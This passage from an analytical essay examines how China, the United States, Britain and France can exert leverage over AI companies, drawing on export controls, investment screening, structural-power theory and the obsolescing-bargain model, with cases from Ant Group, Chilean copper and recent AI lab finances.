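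ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three thresholds in China's draft export rules, any of which would require a company to apply for a licence before exporting a model's core technology: training with at least 10^26 operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. No released Chinese model had reached the training threshold by 20 October, on Epoch AI's estimates, but four had reached the size threshold, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The ranking threshold is the vaguest, because the draft names no ranking body and a high place on one narrow measure could be enough. According to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Akin, the draft would also ban the export of some technologies outright, such as models offered as services after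 training on China's "core data".

The catalogue was still a draft on 20 November, but companies have had to register such exports since 16 October. Registration covers sales of technology, licences to foreign users and any change that puts a Chinese owner of technology under foreign control. ChinaTalk interprets this last item as turning Beijing's decision to undo Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus into a general rule.

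The exemptions are wide. A Chinese company may let foreigners use a restricted model through an app or website without a licence, and the controls leave out technology that is already public. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reported that both companies had completed registration within a week. The claim comes from an account linked to the state broadcaster, so it is the government's version, but quick approval would fit the government's interest. Chinese labs win foreign users largely by publishing their weights, and strict licensing would hurt them in a contest Beijing wants them to win. The draft rule may even have sped up publication, since labs had a reason to release their largest models before it became final, as ChinaTalk notes.

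### Ant Group

Beijing's treatment of Ant Group, the payments company behind Alipay, shows how far it will go against a successful private firm. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, who co-founded the online retailer Alibaba and controlled Ant, criticised financial regulation at a conference in Shanghai. He said Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality because they lent only against collateral, and he compared the Basel accords, the international rules on bank capital, to an old people's club. Ant was about to hold the largest share sale in history, raising about $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong at a valuation above $300 billion.

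On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives. The same day, officials published draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30 percent of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Ant kept about 2 percent of its loans on its own books. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing, and Ant withdrew its Hong Kong listing.

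Regulators had a serious reason to act, because Ant earned fees on loans while banks carried nearly all the risk. Lending rules take longer than nine days to write, so the speech probably affected their timing more than their substance. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Xi himself decided to stop the share sale.

In April 2021 the authorities told Ant to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision and to move its consumer lending into a separate licensed firm. In January 2023 Ma gave up control, and his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6 percent. That July, regulators fined Ant and its affiliates 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million), Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reported. The state newspaper Global Times listed failings in corporate governance, consumer protection and controls on money laundering. The central bank also made Ant close a mutual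 aid scheme for its users, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada. China Daily reported that Ant accepted the penalty and said it had finished the changes regulators wanted.

Ant Group's $984 million fine was about two-fifths of its 2019 profit. *Ant Group gets 'very manageable' $984 million fine* (Chen and Liu, 2023) treated it as the end of the crackdown. Ant's owners had already lost far more than the fine. A share buyback the next day valued the company at about $79 billion, roughly a quarter of its 2020 valuation. Some of that loss came from a general fall in Chinese technology shares, and some from rules that made lending less profitable.

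### What the crackdown cost, and how Beijing courted the sector afterwards

China's investment figures are inconclusive about how much the state lost. Private fixed investment fell by 0.4 percent in 2023 and 0.1 percent in 2024, mostly because property collapsed. Without property, private investment grew by 9.2 percent in 2023. Start-up counts look worse: the database IT Juzi recorded 51,302 new Chinese start-ups in 2018 and 1,202 in 2023, according to figures the *Financial Times* published in 2024. The real fall was probably much smaller, because the database is slow to add young companies. American limits on investment in China also kept money away.

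Officials appeared concerned about the damage. In July 2023, less than two weeks after the fine, the party and the cabinet issued 31 measures to support private business. The Asia Pacific Foundation linked the friendlier approach to weak consumption, youth unemployment and tension with the United States. In February 2025 Xi met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, including Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Two months later the legislature passed a law promising private firms equal treatment. Officials kept all the powers they had used against Ant, including the power to stop a share sale in a day, but they cannot order anyone to found a company.

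### Travel limits on AI staff

Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) translates China's exit rules, which took effect on 15 September 2026. Ministries may stop a citizen from leaving China if that person has broken export control or technology transfer rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. Travel bans for offences such as illegal border crossing last between six months and three years, but the technology ban has no set length. Officials must give written reasons and explain how to seek redress, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

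Lawyers disagree about how much the wording protects people. In a law firm's guide to the rules, Song and Guan (2026) stress that officials need an actual violation and cannot stop people from leaving because of their job or employer alone. Dai Menghao, a trade lawyer quoted in *China tightens exit controls, citing security and fraud risks* (Macau Daily Times, 2026), thinks "may endanger" leaves officials considerable discretion. In September, *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (National Law Review, 2026) noted that the government had issued no guidance on applying the provision. The Cyberspace Administration said the rules target illegal activity, not ordinary travellers, according to *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

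A broader system of travel approval is less certain. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced limits on foreign travel since early 2026, and that by September the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission, even for short trips. Its sources are unnamed, the industry ministry did not respond, and nobody has published a count of the people affected. Song and Guan write that the new regulation creates no general approval system. If the reports are right, the limits rest on unpublished government instructions, so engineers have no public rule to contest.

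China can stop important AI researchers from leaving the country, a power the Defense Production Act does not give an American president. But this power has a drawback for China. The Business Times suggests that ambitious engineers may have to choose between staying home and leaving earlier in their careers, before they are important enough to be stopped.

### Britain's power over sales

Britain's main tool for keeping hold of an AI company is the National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022. A buyer of any nationality must notify the government before acquiring more than 25 percent of a company in AI or any of 16 other sensitive fields. A deal completed without approval is void, and the buyer risks a fine of up to 5 percent of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is greater. Ministers have 30 working days to decide whether to investigate, then up to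 75 more to reach a decision, or longer if the buyer agrees.

The Act also covers sales of assets, including code and trade secrets. In July 2022 ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company. They could probably stop a British lab from licensing its model weights in the same way. Later in 2022 they ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, to sell most of a Welsh chip factory it had bought sixteen months earlier. Buyers have 28 days to ask a court to review such an order, but judges defer heavily to ministers on security. In 2024 the High Court rejected a challenge by LetterOne, an investment firm with sanctioned Russian shareholders, to the forced sale of its British broadband company.

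Britain's National Security and Investment Act gives ministers little power over Google DeepMind, the country's most important AI lab. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the Act covers only acquisitions since November 2020. If Google hired its next researchers in California instead of London, ministers would have no acquisition to review. A transfer of DeepMind's model weights within Google might count as an acquisition, but ministers have not publicly tried to use the Act that way. Google is also subject to American law, which the US government could use to restrict the same technology.

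### France and Mistral

France screens foreign purchases in sensitive fields, including AI. Any foreign buyer needs the economy minister's approval to take control of such a company. A buyer from outside the EU also needs approval to hold more than 25 percent of the votes, or 10 percent if the company is listed. The ministry has 30 working days for a first examination and 45 for a second, and it can require the buyer to keep research and patents in France. Companies can appeal to the administrative courts but often drop the deal first. In December 2020 the American company Teledyne abandoned its purchase of Photonis, which makes night-vision components, after the government refused it. A European investor later bought Photonis for less.

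In France, a minister's public opposition is sometimes enough to stop a foreign takeover. In January 2021 the Canadian retailer Couche-Tard dropped a bid for the supermarket chain Carrefour within days of Bruno Le Maire, the economy minister, opposing it. France has less control over a company that moves abroad without being sold. EU law lets companies convert into the legal form of another member state. Mistral AI, the leading French developer, could therefore move its registered office to Luxembourg unless the authorities found the move abusive, and it could keep its laboratories and staff in Paris.

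So far the French government has mostly used its influence on Mistral's behalf. In November 2023, when Mistral was seven months old, negotiators in Brussels were deciding whether the EU's AI Act should bind the makers of general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy proposed that companies follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, had campaigned against strict rules. Germany also had a promising developer, Aleph Alpha.

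France, Germany and Italy won only part of what they wanted from the EU's AI Act. Their combined population was large enough to block the law in the Council, where member states vote, but a blocking minority also needs a fourth country. The December 2023 agreement kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and added stricter ones for those posing "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations. Models with published weights got lighter documentation duties unless they posed systemic risk. That suited Mistral, which was then publishing its weights. President Macron criticised the agreement within days, but France voted for it in February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a new model whose weights it kept private, which embarrassed those who had defended the company as Europe's independent alternative.

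The French government and Mistral have since grown closer. In February 2025 Macron urged the public to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. The state investment bank Bpifrance holds shares in the company, and in January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement to give the military access to its models. Mistral also has foreign backers. The Dutch firm ASML took the largest stake in its September 2025 funding round, about 11 percent. Mistral's models trail the best American and Chinese ones, but France has no comparable domestic supplier. Punishing Mistral would push French ministries towards foreign suppliers, a problem Beijing does not face when it disciplines one of several strong Chinese labs.

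### Speed, courts and cost in four countries

Costs are harder to compare than speeds, because a blocked sale leaves no record of the investments that other people then decided against.

| | Speed of action | Court review | Cost to the state of using its powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | At once for export control letters, years for antitrust | Independent but often slow, and weak on export controls | Moderate: agencies lose a good product, but rival American labs can replace much of it |
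| China | Days | Very little, and none for data security reviews | Low against one firm, higher when a campaign frightens investors and founders |
| United Kingdom | 30 working days for a first decision, up to 75 more to investigate | Available within 28 days, but judges defer on security | High: Britain has few leading labs, and the most important one has an American parent |
| France | Up to 75 working days for screening, days for a public objection | Available in the administrative courts, though buyers often withdraw first | High: Mistral has no comparable French rival |

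## The view that dependence on investment gives firms power

Punishing an AI firm would badly hurt Britain or France because each has so few. Theorists of structural power think the problem is more general, because any government that relies on private investment has a reason to go easy on investors, however many firms it has and however strong its legal powers are.

### Why officials go easy on business without being asked

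The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private managers decide what to build, where to build it and how many people to hire. Those decisions largely determine jobs, prices and growth, and voters throw out governments that preside over a slump. A government can't order people to invest, so it can only offer inducements such as tax relief, subsidies and helpful laws. Lindblom concluded that an official who understands this will give business a privileged position without having to be "bribed, duped, or pressured" (quoted in Blokland, *Politics is no Match for Business*). Even the Defense Production Act relies on loans, grants and promises to buy when the aim is to expand production.

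Blokland's own example is the car factory that Tesla opened near Berlin in March 2022. For a plant that would start with 12,000 jobs, the government of Brandenburg, one of Germany's poorer states, took on new zoning, access roads and moving a railway station two kilometres. But environmental reviews and residents' appeals continued, so Tesla still had only provisional building permits at the start of 2022, and production began months late.

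Lindblom returned to the subject in his 1982 article "The Market as Prison". Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, illustrates the article's argument by asking why no party would double the minimum wage overnight. Employers would cut jobs and some would move their money abroad, simply to protect their profits. Politicians know this, so they avoid the policy.

The sociologist Fred Block published a Marxist version of the argument in 1977, in an essay he later included in *Revising state theory* (Block, 1987). Block thought that most capitalists understand only the interests of their own companies, whereas many Marxists saw them as a class that knows its common interest and runs the state accordingly. He thought that the people who run the state protect the economy for their own reasons. They need tax revenue and loans, which become scarcer in a slump, and public support,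 which falls when unemployment rises. Private owners therefore have a collective veto over policy, even if none of them sees it that way. The veto works through "business confidence", which adds up each investor's judgement about taxes, labour unrest, regulation and growth.

Block describes what tends to happen when a reforming government wins an election, drawing on cases such as Salvador Allende's Chile. Speculators sell the currency because they expect inflation. If the government continues its reforms, companies raise prices to protect their profits, and money leaves the country. The government then controls prices and currency dealings, which frightens domestic firms into investing less. Unemployment rises, and the government either abandons its programme or loses power. All of this can happen without a conspiracy. Companies also lobby and donate to campaigns, but Block regards this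 as secondary.

Block thought these constraints loosen only in exceptional circumstances, according to the summary in Jacobin's 2020 reprint of *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. He had in mind depressions, wars and postwar rebuilding, when investors' confidence matters less because the economy has already collapsed or the state is buying much of the economy's output. The exception for war could apply to AI, since the more a government relies on AI for fighting, the less it may worry about how investors see its treatment of a lab.

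### Taxes that leave investment alone

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, examined the theory with a formal model and concluded that it is false for policies already in force. Almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued investment if the government taxes the profits that owners take out and spend, but not the profits they reinvest.

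In a simplified example, an owner has $100 of profit and can earn 10 percent a year by investing it. The government taxes whatever she doesn't invest at 40 percent, this year and every year after.

1. If she spends the profit on herself, she pays $40 in tax and has $60 to enjoy.
2. If she invests it, she owes nothing yet, so investing the full $100 costs her only $60 of spending.
3. A year later she has $110. She takes it out, pays 40 percent and keeps $66.
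4. She has exchanged $60 of spending now for $66 a year later. That is a return of 10 percent, the same as if there were no tax.

The tax reduces what she can spend in both years by the same proportion, so it gives her no reason to invest less. An ordinary tax on all profits discourages investment because it takes part of the return.

| Tax | Spending she gives up now | Spending she gains a year later | Return |
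|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $110 | 10% |
| 40% on uninvested profits, already in force | $60 | $66 | 10% |
| 40% on all profits, already in force | $60 | $63.60 | 6% |
| 40% on uninvested profits, starting next year | $100 | $66 | −34% |

The last row shows Przeworski and Wallerstein's qualification to their result. If the government announces the tax this year and starts it next year, the owner can spend her $100 untaxed now or invest it and pay the tax later. She will probably spend it. Investment therefore falls before the tax takes effect and recovers afterward. This is a problem for democracies, which have to debate a tax before passing it. Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995), in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, extended the analysis to owners who can move their money abroad. They found that this mobility limits governments further only when investors expect taxes to rise.

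The United States already has part of such a system. A July 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment, including AI chips, in the year they buy it. Congress could therefore tax the profits of Google or Microsoft more heavily while reducing their spending on chips less than the companies might claim. The higher tax would raise little from a lab that makes no profit. The result also applies only to taxes. A rule that delays a model's release or forbids training it reduces the return on the investment directly, and no tax deduction makes up for that.

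Governments seem to respond to weak investment much as Lindblom and Block would expect. *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations* (Swank, 1992) studied 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984 and found that low business investment was associated with cuts in corporate taxes, with larger cuts during economic crises. Even if a government could safely tax profits, its officials might not risk it in a recession.

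### Where companies earn their money

Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued in 2002 that structural power varies with how easily companies can move between jurisdictions. Their main case is American social policy in the 1930s. Until 1935, a state that taxed employers to pay for unemployment insurance risked losing them to its neighbours, and by the end of 1934 only Wisconsin had passed such a law. The Social Security Act of 1935 taxed employers' payrolls throughout the country and refunded most of the tax in states that set up their own schemes. States no longer gained anything by refusing to set one up, and within two years every state had a scheme.

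American states now compete for data centres in much the same way. More than thirty offer tax exemptions, and Virginia's cost the state $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the state legislature's auditors. A data centre that goes to Ohio instead of Virginia is still in the United States, so the federal government has less reason to join in. States can regulate the sale of models more freely than data centres, because a lab can sell chatbots in a state without building anything there.

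Culpepper and Reinke's *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts* compares the British and American bank rescues of October 2008. The British government wanted all its big banks to take part in raising new capital. HSBC refused, and the plan collapsed. HSBC could risk displeasing the government because it earned most of its revenue outside Britain. In Washington, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson summoned the heads of nine large banks and told them to accept public money. Wells Fargo's chairman objected but signed. The healthy American banks could not defy their regulators because they depended on the American market for their future income. The American government therefore shared in the profits of strong banks, while the British government held shares in the weak ones.

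An American AI lab would find it hard to copy HSBC's position. Like HSBC, the labs sell a great deal abroad, but the Commerce Department can restrict exports of their models by letter, whereas the British government had no comparable control over HSBC's business in Hong Kong. Microsoft and Google also earn a large part of their revenue in the United States, which gives the American government leverage over them even though it wants their investment.

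Companies can also have more structural power when they do nothing. Woll (2016) compared bank rescues in several countries and found that the industry got the best terms where it took no collective action, because the government then had to carry the burden alone. For example, Ireland's government guaranteed nearly all its banks' debts in September 2008, and the losses nearly bankrupted the state. Danish banks, by contrast, jointly agreed to cover part of the losses under their government's guarantee.

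### How much the American economy depends on AI spending

The *Financial Times* put the combined 2026 investment plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion after their first-quarter results, 77 percent more than in 2025. That is a little over 2 percent of annual US GDP, though the companies spend some of it abroad.

Economists disagree about how much AI investment adds to growth. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025. He added that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have raised other spending, making up some of the difference. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed roughly two-fifths of growth in the first nine months of that year to AI-related investment. Jan Hatzius,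 chief economist at Goldman Sachs, thought AI investment had added almost nothing in 2025. Most of the disagreement is about imports. A chip made in Taiwan counts as American investment, but statisticians subtract it as an import, so buying it adds little to American output. If Hatzius is right, much of the immediate loss from a halt in investment would fall on Taiwan and South Korea.

The stock market is more exposed. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Two of them, Apple and Tesla, depend less on AI than the others. A worker with 60 percent of her pension in a fund that tracks the index has about a fifth of her pension in those seven companies, and would lose about a tenth of it if they lost half their value. Gita Gopinath, formerly the second most senior official at the International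 Monetary Fund, estimated in October 2025 that a crash as severe as the one that followed the dotcom boom would cost American households more than $20 trillion. She expected the fall in their spending to reduce growth by about two percentage points.

Shareholders would feel a halt in investment within hours. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said had been cheap to train. The shares recovered by the summer, and the wider economy was barely affected, so a fall in share prices has to last before it troubles a government much. Suppliers would suffer over the following months as customers cancelled orders. In January 2026 Microsoft reported $625 billion in contracted future revenue, about 45 percent of it from OpenAI.

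The argument is weakest on permanent jobs. Virginia's auditors found that a typical data centre has about 1,500 workers on site at the height of construction and about 50 once it is running. A large AI data centre can cost several times as much as Tesla's factory in Brandenburg, which cost about €5 billion. In Lindblom's account, officials worry above all about unemployment, but a government that lost a finished data centre would lose few jobs, so it has more to fear from a sudden stop in construction.

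### The backstop that OpenAI did not get

OpenAI unintentionally tested this view in November 2025. On 5 November its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company hoped for a federal "backstop" to help finance its chips, meaning a government promise to repay lenders if the borrower could not. OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years and expected its annualised revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025. Friar took back the word within hours. The next day David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout for AI. He said the country had at least five major frontier firms and that if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

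The refusal counts against the idea that a lab is too important to fail, but the administration risked little by refusing, because OpenAI was not close to failing. A refusal during a crash would be a better test. The administration was helping AI companies in other ways. On 18 November the Energy Department announced a $1 billion loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. Six days later Sacks clearly illustrated Lindblom's argument when he cited a report that AI investment accounted for half of the country's growth and warned that a reversal would risk a recession. "We can't afford to go backwards," he wrote.

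OpenAI went on to raise the money privately. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, two of which also sell it chips or computing power. OpenAI may still receive federal finance through the planned "national champions" programme, but the reported plan does not include repaying a lab's debts.

A government guarantee of a lab's loans would also have made it much harder for the lab to refuse the Pentagon's terms. McNaugher's critique of *Politics and Markets* describes Lindblom's suggestion that the government could guarantee companies' profits in exchange for more control over them, as it does with defence contractors.

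### Voters, rivals and the firms' own need for growth

Structural power works through officials' fear of what voters will do if growth falters, so it weakens when the same voters dislike the investment. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI, and a tenth said they were more excited than concerned. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which several large technology companies had wanted. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local campaigns, found that opponents had blocked or delayed $98 billion of data centre projects in about three months of 2025. Many residents expected higher electricity bills and few jobs. British banks lost power in a similar way after 2008. They warned that tougher capital rules would reduce lending, but angry voters and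 better-informed regulators took the warnings less seriously than before, and the rules became stricter.

Sacks's point about rival firms is strong when the government is dealing with one company. If the government drives OpenAI out of a market, Google and Anthropic can serve the customers and probably rent the spare computing power. Investors hold Block's veto as a group, so it protects a single lab only when they take that lab's treatment as a sign of what the others can expect. When a rule binds every lab, the government can't rely on rivals to fill the gap, so a warning about lost investment should carry more weight. It carries less when the companies ask for rules, as the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI did in November 2026.

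The labs also need growth at least as urgently as the government does. Chips lose value quickly, and a lab that stops training falls behind its rivals while still owing payments on its computing contracts. If OpenAI threatened to stop investing, it would probably run out of money long before the economy was in recession, so by the reasoning in Nash's model the threat would gain it nothing. Investors could still lose confidence in AI and cause a recession without meaning to, but the labs would be among the first to suffer. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are in a stronger position because they have profitable businesses outside AI and could cut their spending for a year without endangering the company. Washington therefore has more reason to take a warning from them seriously.

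## The view that firms lose leverage once their money is spent

A company can threaten to withhold only money it hasn't spent. Alphabet could cut next year's budget for chips, but it can't take back what it spent on a finished data centre, and the officials who courted the project have less reason to be generous once it is running. Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard Business School, described this pattern in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about American companies abroad, and called it the obsolescing bargain.

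Vernon's clearest cases were mines and oilfields. Before anyone has found ore, the government of a poor country can offer little except good terms. The company is risking its money on a deposit that may be worthless, could go to another country, and knows the business far better than the officials do, so it gets low taxes for decades. If the mine succeeds, the risk is over, the shafts and smelters can't move, and local engineers have learned to run them. Even if everyone acted in good faith at the start, the original terms now look like a giveaway, and a politician can win votes by promising to change them.

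### Copper in Chile

The political scientist Theodore Moran followed one such bargain over half a century in *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence* (1974). By the 1920s two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, controlled Chile's largest copper mines and paid very little tax. By the early 1950s the state was taking well over half of their profits, partly by making them buy pesos at an artificial exchange rate, and the companies had largely stopped expanding. In 1955 Chile cut their taxes in the hope of new investment. The companies had regained some leverage because the government wanted more mines. Anaconda opened one, but Kennecott spent little, and Chilean politicians of both left and right came to regard the concessions as wasted.

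Eduardo Frei won the presidency in 1964 after promising to take a share in the mines, and Kennecott offered to sell the state 51 percent of its mine, El Teniente. Chile paid $80 million. Kennecott lent that money to the new joint company to expand the mine, so it put little new money at risk, and the US government's Export-Import Bank lent another $110 million. Kennecott made the Chilean state guarantee its loan and insured it with the US government. It also signed long-term sales contracts with customers in Europe and Asia, then sold the right to collect the payments to European banks and the Japanese trading house Mitsui. The head of its Chilean business said that anyone who seized the mine would have to quarrel with customers, lenders and governments on three continents.

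In July 1971, under President Salvador Allende, Chile's Congress voted unanimously to nationalise the big mines anyway. Allende's government then deducted from the two companies' compensation what it considered excess profits, anything above 12 percent a year since 1955, and concluded that it owed them nothing for their largest mines. Kennecott's precautions helped it recover money. In February 1972 it persuaded a New York court to freeze the accounts of Chilean state agencies, and Allende agreed to honour most of the guaranteed loan. Anaconda, which had put in more of its own money and involved fewer outsiders, recovered little until after the 1973 coup, when the military government settled with both companies.

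### Why a firm may refuse to build

An example shows why governments can lose from this too. Suppose a project costs 40 and yields 100, and the firm could earn a net 20 by investing elsewhere. The government gets nothing if the firm stays away. The project's profit of 60 is 40 more than the firm's alternative. Under Nash's equal split, the firm nets 40, which is its 20 plus half of that extra 40, and the government gets 20.

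Then the firm builds, and the government reopens the terms. The firm has spent its 40 and could salvage only 10 by closing the project and selling the equipment. The project still yields 100, so after the firm's fallback of 10 and the government's of 0, the two sides have 90 to split. The firm gets 10 + 45 = 55 and the government gets 45. After the 40 it spent, the firm nets 15, less than the 20 it could have earned elsewhere. If it foresees this, it won't build, and the government will get nothing instead of 20. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

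The firm needs only 5 more to be no worse off than elsewhere, and there are several ways to provide it.

| | Firm's fallback | Government's fallback | Firm's net gain | Government's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms agreed before building | 20 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Terms reopened after building | 10 | 0 | 15 | 45 |
| Reopened, but a breakdown would cost the government 10 | 10 | −10 | 20 | 40 |
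| Reopened, but the equipment would sell for 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Reopened, but the government had paid 5 of the cost | 10 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Kennecott tried the method in the third row by giving foreign lenders and customers a reason to retaliate. A cash grant paid before construction protects a firm because the government can't easily get it back. A tax holiday is weaker protection because a later legislature can repeal it.

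### What happened outside mining

In *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments* (1982), Nathan Fagre and Louis Wells examined American manufacturers in Latin America, where many governments were pushing companies to accept local partners. They measured a company's success by how much of its subsidiary it kept. Companies kept more if they spent heavily on research or advertising, or exported through their own foreign branches. They kept less where several competitors could offer the government the same thing. These traits explained only part of the variation, and the study is better evidence of what gives a company leverage than of whether it loses that leverage over time.

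In *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (1987), Stephen Kobrin tested whether firms' bargaining power declines over time, using data on more than 500 subsidiaries of American manufacturers. He found that bargaining power affected ownership, but he did not find the built-in decline in firms' power that Vernon had seen in mining. A copper mine keeps producing under new owners, whereas a seized factory gradually falls behind if the parent company stops sending it new designs and buying its parts. Ownership is a narrow measure, though, because a government can raise a company's taxes while leaving it in full control of its factory.

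By the time Ravi Ramamurti wrote *The Obsolescing "Bargaining Model"?* (2001), many developing countries had spent two decades lowering barriers to foreign companies. He attributed this to a second tier of bargaining, in which rich countries negotiated investment rules with poorer ones, directly or through bodies such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Those rules limited what a host government could demand from any one company. Many investment treaties, for instance, let a foreign company take a government to international arbitration.

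*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Lorraine Eden, Stefanie Lenway and Douglas Schuler, 2005) treats the terms of entry as only the first of many deals. A company and a government keep bargaining over taxes, standards, trade and other issues, and the company can lobby and find allies at every stage. This model describes a technology company better than Vernon's single bargain does, but it's harder to prove wrong because it allows leverage to move in either direction.

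### A company facing its own government

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* applies the theory to AI. Its chapter *AI's Political Impact* warns that once a company has paid for a data centre or chip factory, the government can raise an agreed tax rate, renegotiate access to land or electricity, require companies to store data locally or, in extreme cases, take the assets. The Bank's economists think sudden changes frighten firms more than strict rules do. Firms that expect sudden changes make shorter commitments and share less of what they know.

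The economists also think that AI firms can credibly threaten to leave, because their customers would find it costly to switch. Governments still compete to attract them. India, for instance, has promised foreign cloud providers and data centre operators a tax holiday until 2047.

The Bank is writing about foreign companies in developing countries, as Vernon was. A domestic company has some advantages over them. Its staff and shareholders vote, members of Congress want its offices in their districts, and it can't easily become the foreign enemy that Anaconda was in Chilean politics. But it lacks the ally that foreign investors usually rely on, their home government. After Chile took the mines, the U.S. Export-Import Bank refused to lend Chile money for Boeing airliners. An American lab in a dispute with Washington has no second government behind it, and investment treaties don't let a company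 sue its own state. Leaving is also harder. About 71 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from the United States, according to Protos' *LIVE*, an account of the company's stock market debut.

Domestic companies have suffered hold-ups before. American railway companies laid 33,000 miles of track between 1868 and 1871, by the World Bank's figures, and in 1874 Wisconsin capped the rates they could charge on lines they had already built. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1877, but by then Wisconsin's legislature had removed the caps because the railways had stopped building there and had campaigned hard for repeal. Much of that building would probably have stopped anyway, since a depression had begun in 1873. Still, Wisconsin had much less power over future lines than over existing ones.

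### Chips that wear out and weights that can move

A data centre's building and power lines last for decades, but most of the money goes on chips and other equipment that lose their value within years. The owner must therefore decide repeatedly whether to replace that equipment. In 2025 Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of change in AI. Virginia's tax exemption for data centres applies to purchases of equipment. If the state repealed it, owners would pay more only on the next set of chips, which they could install in another state, such as Ohio.

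The example with a cost of 40 can show how much this matters. Suppose the same investment comes up repeatedly. A government that keeps the original deal gets 20 each time. A government that reopens the deal gets 45 once and nothing afterwards, because the firm never invests again. If d is what a gain in the next round is worth today, keeping the deal is better when

20 / (1 − d) > 45, which means d > 5/9, or about 0.56

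If the rounds come five years apart, a government should keep its word as long as it discounts the future by less than about 12 percent a year. If they come twenty years apart, as they might for a mine, the limit falls to about 3 percent, and far more governments would be tempted to break their word. The short life of chips therefore protects the firms that buy them, but less than this calculation implies, because an official who expects to leave office in two years may care little about the next round. The calculation also assumes that no other company would step in, which Sacks's point about rival labs makes doubtful in the United States.

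The owner's leverage in the next round also depends on what other places offer. The Carnegie Endowment reports that limits on grid capacity and permits are tightening in the United States while Gulf states offer developers energy and capital. Local limits such as Texas's pause on data centres also make it harder to build in the United States.

Model weights fit Vernon's theory least well. A lab can copy them to another country in hours, though export controls may forbid it. They also become outdated faster than chips. A government that seized a lab's best model would have something like Kobrin's factory without its parent company, useful for a while but soon behind competing models. A lab that keeps producing better models therefore has something new to bargain with every few months, while one that stopped improving would lose its leverage quickly, however much it had spent.

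### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic rents most of its computing power, so it's less tied to a fixed building than Kennecott was to a mine, but its long contracts can have much the same effect. Reuters, which in September 2026 saw a confidential draft of the prospectus for the company's share sale, reported that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six suppliers, and that about 80 percent of the sum was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use (*Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, carried by CNA).

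| Supplier | Amount in the draft | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Equipment leases that neither side can cancel except after a default |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion, to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it uses less |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | Similar to Google's |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion, to 2029 | Largely cancellable at 90 days' notice |
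| Microsoft | $31.4 billion, to May 2033 | Non-cancellable unless Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not reported |

The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft deals add up to about $414 billion, which accounts for the 80 percent.

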